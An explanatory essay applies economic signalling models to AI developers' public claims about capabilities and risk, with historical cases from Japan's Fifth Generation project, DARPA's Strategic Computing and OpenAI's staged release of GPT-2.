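# Signalling in AI research: how incentives shape public claims about capabilities and risk

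## How signals carry information, and when they fail to

In economics and political science, a signal is a statement or action from which other people infer something they cannot observe. For example, employers infer ability from a degree, and governments infer resolve from troops on a border. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the hidden facts are mostly how capable and dangerous developers' systems are and what the developers intend to do with them. A few companies hold most of the direct evidence, and they also need money, staff, customers and a tolerant government. Their public claims about AI are therefore also claims about themselves, and signalling theory helps listeners work out how much they can learn from those claims.

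Suppose a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, announces that its newest model can do much of the work of the lab's own researchers, and that it will delay the model's release by three months for safety tests. An investor concludes that the company is ahead and that large sales will follow. A rival learns how far behind it may be and has to decide whether to hurry. A graduate weighing job offers sees the lab as the place to do interesting work under careful managers. A regulator may conclude that the technology needs a law, or that this company needs less watching than the others. Customers want to know when they can buy the model, and the public wonders whether to be afraid of it.

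These six audiences (investors, rivals, recruits, regulators, customers and the public) receive the same words. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out more generally that one public signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, and that a company's visible actions and omissions can be signals just as its press releases can. A company would like investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe, but it cannot tell each group separately. A listener who wants to know whether an announcement is true therefore has to ask first what the company would have said if it were false.

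### A cost that only some senders can bear

The standard account of how a signal can inform comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot tell apart two kinds of applicant, one whose work is worth 1 and one whose work is worth 2. Before applying, people can acquire some amount of education, y. In the model, education teaches nothing useful but takes money and effort. Acquiring y units costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2.

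Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will get either y* units or none, because education short of y* or beyond it earns nothing extra. A less productive applicant keeps 2 − y* by meeting the requirement and 1 by getting no education, and so won't meet it if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant keeps 2 − y*/2 by meeting it, and so will if y* is below 2. Only a requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, for instance, studying would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, so only the more productive choose it over the wage of 1. When the employer later sees how everyone performs, the results confirm the rule. Economists call this a separating outcome because the two types behave differently, so the signal carries information about productivity.

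Sorting applicants this way can leave all of them worse off. If the two kinds were equally common and education did not exist, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive get 1, and the more productive also end up with less than 1.5 after the cost of their education. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 adds waste without making the sorting more accurate, so the size of a sacrifice can be a poor measure of sincerity.

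If education instead costs everybody y, an applicant of either kind keeps 2 − y* by meeting the requirement and 1 by skipping it. The same choice is therefore best for both kinds, and the employer learns nothing from a diploma, however much it costs. Similarly, a company that hires a stadium to launch a product pays the same rent whether the product is good or mediocre. If it also expects the same sales either way, buyers learn only that it could pay the rent. But if buyers of a mediocre product would drift away within a month, only the seller of a good one would earn the rent back, and hiring the stadium would be some evidence of quality. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, accordingly says that a signal is informative only if its costs or its benefits depend on what the sender privately knows.

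A signal can also become a formality. Under Spence's original costs, with the two kinds of worker equally common, if the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is unproductive, both kinds will acquire exactly 0.4 units and collect the average wage of 1.5. The less productive keep 1.1 after the cost of education, more than the 1 they would get without it. Everyone has the credential, so the employer can't use it to tell the two kinds apart. This is a pooling outcome, and Spence concluded from it that a job can keep a stable prerequisite that conveys no information. Published statements of AI ethics are a plausible example, once every large developer has one. Publishing a statement then keeps a company from looking bad but doesn't distinguish it from the rest. Rosenstock holds that such declarations signal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical behaviour.

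Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. But AI companies make claims month after month to the same investors and officials, who can track how accurate those claims turn out to be.

### What free talk can convey

Most public claims about AI cost nothing to make, and the audience cannot check them at the time. Economists call this cheap talk. In the worst case, the speaker wants the listener to believe the best whatever the truth is, as a company raising money wants a high valuation whether or not it deserves one. A rational listener then cannot be persuaded, as Little shows. If some sentence did raise the listener's opinion, every speaker would use it, so the listener could not use it to tell speakers apart.

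Senders and listeners usually have some interests in common, however. A lab may want customers to overrate its model slightly, but not so much that they end up disappointed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases like this, where interests partly align. The truth is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which only the sender observes. It might represent a lab's progress towards some capability. The listener chooses an action a and suffers a loss of (θ − a)², so the listener wants to match the truth. The sender's loss is (θ + b − a)², so the sender wants the action to exceed the truth by b, the bias. If b is 1/20, a lab whose progress is 0.50 wants the world to act as if it were 0.55.

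Even a bias of 0.05 makes exact reports unsustainable. If listeners took the lab's number at face value, the lab would add 0.05, and if they learned to subtract 0.05, it would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value. A sender can then exaggerate only by claiming the next interval up, which would raise listeners' estimates by more than most senders want.

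The arithmetic is short. A listener who knows only the interval acts on its midpoint, and a sender exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side. From this Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives a rule for the boundaries: the next one equals twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus 4b. Put differently, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2. Three intervals of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 fill the scale if x is 2/15, or about 0.13. Four will not fit, because the increments alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) add up to 1.2. So the lab has at most three distinguishable things to say:

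| Message | True progress | What the listener assumes | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Early days" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| "Coming along" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "Remarkable" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

When a lab wants to seem more capable than it is, its highest claim is the vaguest. Labs that have nearly arrived and labs that are not quite halfway there both say "remarkable", so the word covers more than half the scale. "Early days" is fairly precise, because such a lab has little reason to say it unless it is true. When a speaker wants to seem less dangerous than it is, the pattern reverses, and its reassurances are vaguer than its admissions.

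Three messages reduce the listener's average squared error from 0.083 with no information to about 0.016. The sender gains as well, since in this model its expected loss is the listener's error plus b². But the number of messages that can work falls quickly as interests diverge. Even two messages need intervals of length x and x + 4b, and once b reaches 1/4 the difference between them takes up the whole scale, so no information gets through at that bias or above. Communication can also fail when the bias is small, because there is always an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the listener pays no attention.

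Comparisons are sometimes credible when boasts are not. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, knows what each is worth to a buyer who will take at most one, and cares only about making a sale. The buyer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but can believe the seller who says the first is better than the second, because the seller does not mind which one the buyer takes. Making this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a developer's claim that its model is better at programming than at prose deserves more trust than its claim that the model is superb.

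Concern for reputation is a limited safeguard against uninformed claims. In Little's model, an expert who admits to knowing nothing looks incompetent, so uninformed experts guess, and they sound as confident as informed ones. Listeners still learn something about the question, since some of the speakers do know the answer, but they can't tell which ones. People forecasting when AI will reach some milestone face the same incentive to guess, especially if the date is so far off that nobody will soon hold them to account for an error.

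### Evidence that a listener can check

Some claims can be backed by proof. A company can refuse to let outsiders test its model, but if it lets them run their own tests, it cannot fake the results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this kind of verifiable disclosure in 1981, using models in which a sender may withhold information but may not lie. They found that, under the right conditions, the sender reveals everything, including bad news, which is a surprisingly good outcome compared with cheap talk.

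Little illustrates the argument with a numerical example. In it, each company has a test score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and either publishes its true score or says nothing. If only companies above 1/2 publish, listeners know that a silent company scored between 0 and 1/2, and they assume the average, 1/4. But a company with 0.4 would rather publish than be taken for 0.25, and so would every other company between 1/4 and 1/2. Once those companies publish, listeners assume that the ones still silent scored 1/8, which leads the next group to publish, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It ends with every company disclosing except, perhaps, the very worst, which is the reason to read silence as bad news.

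Unravelling requires that companies lose nothing by disclosing. Autor (2010), in *Lecture Note 18*, stresses that the principle leaves open what happens when disclosure is credible but the discloser loses something by it. Suppose a company that publishes loses the equivalent of 0.1 on the scale. The company at the margin then scores 0.2, because at that point its score minus 0.1 equals half its score. Every company below it keeps quiet, and listeners rightly assume a score of 0.1. If the loss rises to 0.5 or more, even the best company doesn't publish. For an AI developer, publishing may take staff time, reveal a trade secret to a rival, or describe a weakness that an attacker could use. Some of these are good reasons to keep quiet, but a company with something to hide can give the same ones.

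Unravelling also fails when outsiders do not know whether a company has any evidence to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has run the test, and a company that has not run it cannot prove that. A model with no published score may then be untested, and untested models average 0.5, or it may have been tested and done poorly. In equilibrium, companies publish scores above about 0.41 and withhold lower ones, and outsiders expect a score of about 0.41 from any model without a published one. If nine companies in ten have run the test, the threshold drops to 0.24, because a missing score is more likely to mean a poor result. A test missing from a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and risks, is ambiguous for the same reason. The test may have gone badly, or nobody may have run it. A rule that requires developers to run a named test, or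 to register tests before they start, makes silence easier to interpret even if it never forces anyone to publish a result.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from talk, where lying has no consequences for the sender, to proof, where lying is impossible. Much of what companies say falls in between, where lying is possible but has consequences. A chief executive's prediction in an interview is close to consequence-free talk, while a revenue figure in a securities filing is far from it, because a false figure can lead to investigations and lawsuits.

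### Four ways to make a promise expensive

Intentions are harder to prove than test scores, since no document can show what a company will do next year. Scholars of international relations have long studied this problem, because governments make threats and promises that others have reason to doubt. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment so public that their own audiences will punish them for breaking it, or sink costs, by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops.

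Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards, which leaves two more combinations. Installment costs fall due later, whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be partly recovered by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters gets some value from them if it goes to war. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which also treats Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as a costly signal of restraint.

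| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What later conduct changes | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Nothing | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | Nothing | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
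| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can recoup some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements among sunk costs. A government that introduces them may well show that it is serious, but a company that obeys them shows very little, because its careless competitors have to obey them too, as in Spence's equal-cost case. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other countries, so outsiders may overestimate or underestimate how costly a signal is to its sender.

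In 2017, Quek tested whether people respond to such costs as the theory expects, in an experiment with 1,707 American adults. Each read about a Country X that threatens war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, and only the high cost raised credibility. Reducible costs raised it even when they were low. The experiment measured what people believed, not whether those beliefs were justified, and its reducible cost was unusually simple because X recovered all of it by carrying out the threat. Still, the results suggest that small costs mostly have little effect, and that a sender who wants to be believed has a reason to take on a large one.

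Signalling is harder when insincere actors have as much to gain from being believed as sincere ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that expects to build AI powerful enough to dominate other countries and wants to assure them that it will not. A restrained government would give something up to be believed, because it wants to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive government would give up at least as much, because it wants both to avoid the attack and to exploit its advantage later. No sunk or installment cost can separate the two, because the aggressive government would accept any cost that the restrained one would.

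Tying hands could work in principle, if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the gain. But a state that has outgrown all its rivals may have little to fear from their disapproval. Patell and Guest think somewhat better of reducible costs, such as valuable assets that a government places in escrow, recovers if it keeps its word and forfeits if it doesn't. Even then, the gain from breaking the promise may far exceed any deposit. They add that the classic models assume each sender has a fixed character, whereas governments change their personnel and people change their minds, so a signal can be sincere when it is sent and still be a poor guide to conduct five years later. Both points apply to companies, though on a smaller scale. A company that promises to slow down when the technology becomes dangerous would have to do so just when it is likely to gain most from going ahead, and other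 people may be in charge by then.

### How far a signal should move a listener

Most real signals fall somewhere between pure noise and perfect separation of types. The likelihood ratio measures where a signal falls in that range. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose labs with a real breakthrough announce one nine times in ten, and labs without one make the same announcement three times in ten. The ratio of the two rates is 3. A listener who initially gave a lab a 20% chance of having a breakthrough, or odds of 1 to 4, should multiply those odds by 3 after the announcement. The new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%, so the listener should still think the claim more likely false than true. If labs without a breakthrough also announced one nine times in ten, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate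 would stay at 20%. In Spence's separating outcome the ratio is infinite because no unproductive applicant has the diploma, while in a pooling outcome it is 1.

In the example, a lab with a breakthrough stays quiet one time in ten and a lab without one seven times in ten, so silence divides the odds of a breakthrough by 7 and lowers the estimate to about 3%. The average of the 43% estimate after an announcement and the 3% estimate after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 20%. A proof by Little shows that a rational listener's average belief, across all the things a sender might say, always equals the belief the listener started with. A company that gains credit whenever it announces something therefore loses credit whenever it has nothing to announce, at least with an audience that keeps track of its silences.

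How much listeners can learn from a lab's announcement of a breakthrough depends partly on how often labs announce breakthroughs they haven't made. Nobody publishes that rate, so listeners can only estimate it from earlier claims that have since proved true or false.

### Lies, honest mistakes and selective reporting

A claim can be a signal and still be honest. Spence remarked that students need not think of their education as signalling; it is enough that education pays. The online essay *You can’t signal to rubes* objects to the common use of "signalling" for any behaviour that tricks naive people into thinking well of someone, and asks why there would still be naive people to trick. Nobody is fooled in the models above. The employer pays each applicant correctly, and the listener who hears "remarkable" assumes 0.73, which is right on average.

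Lying is narrower because it requires the speaker to assert something they believe to be false. Showing that someone lied takes evidence of what they believed, such as an internal memo that contradicts the press release. A claim that turns out wrong is not enough, because the speaker may have been sincerely mistaken. Rosenstock warns against treating every misleading signal as a hostile act, since the sender may have had no particular intention behind it.

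Incentives can shape even sincere claims. Rosenstock draws on evolutionary game theory, in which rewarded behaviour spreads whether or not anyone chose it for the reward. If investors prefer founders who expect enormous results soon, those founders will get the money and run the companies, and their public forecasts will be too high on average even though each founder is sincere. The bias comes from which founders get funded, so looking for a liar won't explain it.

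Selective reporting can also mislead without any false statement. Suppose a developer accurately reports three tests on which its model beat a rival's. If it ran only those three, the results are decent evidence that its model is better. A better model that wins each test with probability 0.8 would win all three about 51% of the time, while an equal model, which wins half its tests, would do so 12.5% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of about 4. But if the developer ran ten tests and reported only three wins, the ratio falls to about 1.06, because an equal model would win at least three tests about 95% of the time and a better one almost always would. The same three results are then almost no evidence that the model is better, and readers can't tell which case applies unless they know how many tests the developer ran.

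## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programmes it set off, 1981 to 1992

A government's decision to fund research signals what its advisers believe. Foreign officials rarely see the advice, and the scientists who help them interpret the decision often want funding themselves. This is partly why Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, announced in 1981, helped bring about large programmes in the United States, Britain and the European Community. Agencies elsewhere had already raised and lowered expectations of AI through their announcements.

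In July 1958 the United States Navy, which funded the work, presented the perceptron to the press. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed it as a simple network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Reporters watched an IBM computer learn, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The demonstration didn't support this forecast, because a device that could never do more than sort cards would also have passed. Even so, the forecast was less foolish than it looked by 1970, since distant descendants of the perceptron do now talk, see and write.

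Britain's Science Research Council sent the opposite signal in 1973, when it published a survey of AI it had commissioned from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had yet had the impact its researchers once promised. His main technical reason was that the possibilities a program must search multiply so fast that methods which work on toy problems fail on real ones. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities. A council with a tight budget can benefit from hearing that a field deserves less money, and this one chose both the reviewer and the question. Still, Lighthill had no AI grant to protect, and he gave reasons that specialists could dispute, as several did in a televised debate.

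### What Japan announced

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held an international conference to present its plan for a new kind of computer. MITI counted four earlier generations, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The fifth would store knowledge as facts and rules and draw conclusions from them. In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) under the engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi, with about 40 researchers, most on loan from computer companies.

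*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an overview of the project's targets by Koichi Furukawa, one of its researchers. ICOT was to spend three years on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype. The prototype would have about a thousand processors working in parallel and would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of reasoning) per second. Programmers would use logic programming, in which they state facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them.

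The planners were less definite about what the finished machine would do for its users. They spoke of computers that understood speech, pictures and ordinary language. Their most specific target was machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in a *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that calling all this "knowledge information processing" promised important advances without committing anyone to a particular performance. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the most ambitious claim was also the vaguest. A critic could hold MITI to the number of processors, and perhaps to the translation figure, but to little else. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, held that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets.

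Other countries accused Japan of living off foreign science, and according to *The fifth generation project*, a visitor's trip report, MITI also meant the project to refute that charge by producing original research and sharing it. Furukawa likewise describes a deliberate shift from catching up with foreign industry to risky work that would contribute to world science. MITI invited foreign institutes to take part and published interim results at international conferences. A ministry that planned to corner a market with the results would have had little reason to give them away, so this openness was some evidence that MITI was sincere. Many people abroad still saw a bid for dominance, because Japan had recently overtaken American producers of cars and memory chips.

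The announcement cost MITI very little. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) reported a $450 million commitment from the Japanese government, but MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. *Progress on the project* (Ahl, 1984) puts the first year's allocation at 470 million yen, about $2 million, rising to 5.1 billion yen, or $22 million, in 1984. The participating companies had lent staff but contributed no money by then, and many had at first thought the project too idealistic. These firms knew the technology and the people, so an outsider could learn more from their reluctance than from the ministry's enthusiasm.

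Over eleven years, MITI spent 54.15 billion yen on the project, or $416.54 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). This looks close to the $450 million reported in Time only because the yen had risen so much. At the 1984 exchange rate, $450 million would have been more than 100 billion yen, about twice what the project received.

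### A useful alarm

Edward Feigenbaum led one of the main American groups building expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, based partly on visits to Japan. They argued that knowledge-based computing would dominate the computer industry by the 1990s and that America would lose the industry to Japan without a coordinated effort of its own. They proposed a national centre for knowledge technology. Feigenbaum gave the same warning to a committee of the House of Representatives, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing".

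Feigenbaum stood to gain if Congress believed this. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme, notes that he had long received money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, and that he recommended DARPA to Congress as a suitable body to respond. He had also co-founded two expert-systems companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later won work under the new programme. None of this shows that he was insincere, but he would have profited from the alarm whether Japan was close to success or far from it, so the alarm alone should have done little to persuade Congress.

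McCarthy, who had also visited ICOT, provided better evidence the same year. He had asked who was working on common sense, which was his own subject and one of the project's stated goals, and was told that nobody was. He predicted that ICOT would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he regarded as straightforward engineering. He doubted that it could make computers intelligent in ten years, because that needed discoveries no one could schedule. Both judgements held up. McCarthy also observed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their governments, in language that suggested only one country's computer industry could survive. He recommended more money for proposals that researchers think up themselves, which would have benefited researchers like him.

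### Selling Strategic Computing

DARPA had begun planning before the book came out. Robert Kahn, the head of its computing office, believed that tight budgets in the 1970s had held the field back and that several lines of research were ready to produce results. In September 1982 he drafted a six-year proposal costing between $648 million and $730 million, and justified spending that much by citing competition with Japan. His May 1983 draft cited the Soviet Union instead. The research plan stayed much the same, which suggests that Kahn would have wanted the money whatever the foreign threat.

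Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the plan through Congress. Roland and Shiman report that Cooper, Kahn and others travelled to Japan to judge the threat, and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. He said this after the Japanese project had disappointed, and may have remembered more scepticism than he felt in 1983. If his recollection is right, though, he encouraged members of Congress to fear something he did not fear himself. Whether he lied to them depends on exactly what he said in private conversations.

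Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year. That request was already more than twice what MITI gave ICOT in 1984. An official who played down the danger would have been arguing against his own budget to people eager to increase it. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

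The legislators also wanted to know what the money would buy, which made DARPA's promises much more specific than Kahn thought wise. Kahn compared the research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described in advance what they would find. Cooper insisted on military applications and dates. DARPA asked leading researchers for ambitious but realistic predictions of where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough funding. Kahn agreed to supply the resulting timelines only if the plan named no author.

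DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised machines with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, and proposed about $600 million for the first five years. One application was an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle that would travel 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems applied 50 to 100. The forecasts ran to 1993, but Cooper and Kahn both left the agency in 1985, before anyone could hold them to the results.

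Specialists had little reason to object to the claims. According to Roland and Shiman, computer scientists doubted them but welcomed the money and treated any exaggeration as DARPA's problem. "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money," one participant told a conference in 1985. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, was an exception. He warned on a Pentagon advisory panel that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". His dissent appeared in a generally favourable report in December 1984, a year after Congress had voted the funds.

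### The other responses

In models of technology races, pursuit means that a rival speeds up its own research after learning something about a competitor. Gaines writes in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the Japanese proposal came as a shock but Western research quickly reoriented to match it. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to pool their long-range research, and Congress helped in 1984 by limiting the antitrust damages that such ventures could face. Britain had sent a delegation to the 1981 conference, and its Alvey programme restored much of the support that AI had lost after the Lighthill report, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The European Community started ESPRIT, a programme of joint research between companies and universities.

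| Programme | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–93 | About 54 billion yen, all from MITI |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–93 | $600 million planned for the first five years; $1 billion spent over ten |
| MCC (United States) | 1983–2000 | Nearly $70 million a year by 1985, from member companies |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–90 | £350 million planned, about £200 million of it public |
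| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public |

These sums exaggerate the effect of the Japanese announcement. Much of the money went to microelectronics and ordinary software, where Japanese competition was real but unrelated to artificial intelligence, and some of the programmes would probably have existed in another form without it. The announcement gave their advocates a deadline and a rival, which are easier to explain to a minister than the state of research on parallel processing.

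### What the money bought

ICOT came fairly close to its hardware targets. Its largest parallel machine had 512 processors, about half the planned thousand. Kahaner's figures imply roughly 200,000 inferences per second per processor. If the work divided evenly, the whole machine would reach about 100 million, the bottom of the target range. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* calls the system the fastest symbol-processing machine. The system lacked the broad command of language, speech and images that had made the project famous, and few people outside ICOT could use it because the software ran only on ICOT's special hardware. Ordinary workstations had meanwhile become fast and cheap. Bibel put the economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero", though he thought the impact might still prove enormous and was the wrong test for basic research.

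The praise also came largely from interested parties. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes an evaluation workshop at which one logic-programming researcher after another commended the project and urged two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. Shapiro compared the event to psychological warfare, though he belonged to the same field and ICOT had drawn on his work. Most speakers conceded that the hardware mattered less than the software, and all seemed to agree that dependence on special machines had limited the software's influence. These admissions are weaker evidence of candour than they would usually be, because they also supported the request for money. Somebody would have to adapt the software to ordinary computers, and MITI did fund a two-year follow-on project to do so.

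Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing in the United States produced some remarkable technology but never the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped that goal and carried on under the name of high-performance computing. By then money for AI was already shrinking. The market for computers built to run Lisp, the main American AI language, collapsed in 1987 as general-purpose machines caught up with them, and companies found expert systems expensive to maintain. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that November, cut AI projects heavily. Inflated promises made such cuts easier to defend, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the decline, because cheaper hardware would have ruined the Lisp companies anyway. MITI, by contrast, raised its average spending on the Fifth Generation project from about 5.5 billion yen a year in the middle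 stage to 7 billion between 1989 and 1991.

The project's defenders have a reasonable case on the science. Bibel credits ICOT with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and that parallel processing could bring large gains. Its researchers designed a parallel logic language and wrote a complete operating system in it, which even the sceptics at the workshop admired. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thought the plan was the most valuable part, because making it brought Japan's experts to a shared view of the future that industry could then use. On that view, the announcement benefited Japan even where its forecasts failed.

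Training is harder to assess. Watkins quotes a June 1992 New York Times article that lists hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers trained in advanced computer science among the project's benefits. Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers employed on the project, so the larger numbers must include people who worked on related tasks in their own companies. Some of them would have learned similar things elsewhere.

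Fuchi did not make the boldest promises. In April 1984 he told Ahl that he had long been "very skeptical" of AI, and that applications Feigenbaum had described, such as better yields for fishing fleets and better energy management, were unrealistic within ten years. Fuchi had a motive to keep expectations low because he would have to deliver the results, while Feigenbaum had a motive to raise them. The warning came late for foreign governments. Congress had funded the first year of Strategic Computing four months earlier, and the Alvey programme and ESPRIT were already starting.

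## Two models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

American AI developers announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but withheld both models because of the harm that other people might do with them. Both models existed, whereas governments in the 1980s had responded to a Japanese machine that nobody had built. A developer that withholds a model for this reason implies that the model is powerful, that a general release would do serious damage, and that the developer cares enough to forgo the benefits. A developer can be right about the model's power and wrong about the damage, so each claim needs its own evidence.

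### GPT-2 in four instalments

In early 2019, OpenAI was a non-profit research laboratory with no product to sell. On 14 February it described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and it could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the model's developers, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, training data and training code.

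OpenAI expressed more doubt about withholding GPT-2 than the later controversy suggests. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped mainly to give researchers time to discuss what to do while fewer organisations had such a model. It also admitted choosing its sample texts by hand, estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and mentioned that it was hiring.

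In May OpenAI followed this refusal with a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, waiting after each to see how people used it, while selected universities studied the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters released | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Other researchers could reproduce the full model |
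| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Other developers caught up well before OpenAI released the last instalment of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI noted, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, although nobody had yet published a model as large as the one OpenAI was holding back. OpenAI had said in February that others could replicate its work, and two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, soon did so and let anyone download their copy. *OpenGPT-2*, the post they wrote with colleagues, was subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too" and pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate.

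The research partners confirmed that GPT-2 wrote convincingly. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. When Cornell later asked people to rate the text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, the half-size model 6.72 and the quarter-size model 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. The scores also suggest that withholding it after August had protected people from very little, since they could already use the half-size model, which was almost as persuasive.

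OpenAI had less evidence for its forecast of harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that such misuse was possible. OpenAI found people discussing the model's use for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as its developers feared, a campaign using it would probably have come to light, because the half-size model had been public since August and the Brown copy for nearly as long. Still, that was only a few months, and synthetic text is hard to spot. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of it, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The lack of known misuse is therefore only moderate evidence against the forecast.

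### A stunt or a precedent

Most academic specialists in language processing disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up their complaints by saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate media hype. In reactions collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing scientists who wanted to reproduce the work, and Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI". Riedl thought the work was good but that withholding the model inflated its reputation, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

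Riedl's objection is the more serious one because it holds even if the model was impressive. Until a model is published, its reputation depends on what people imagine it might do rather than on what users find. In this case, though, OpenAI had described its methods well enough for others to copy them, and people waited about six months for an independent check.

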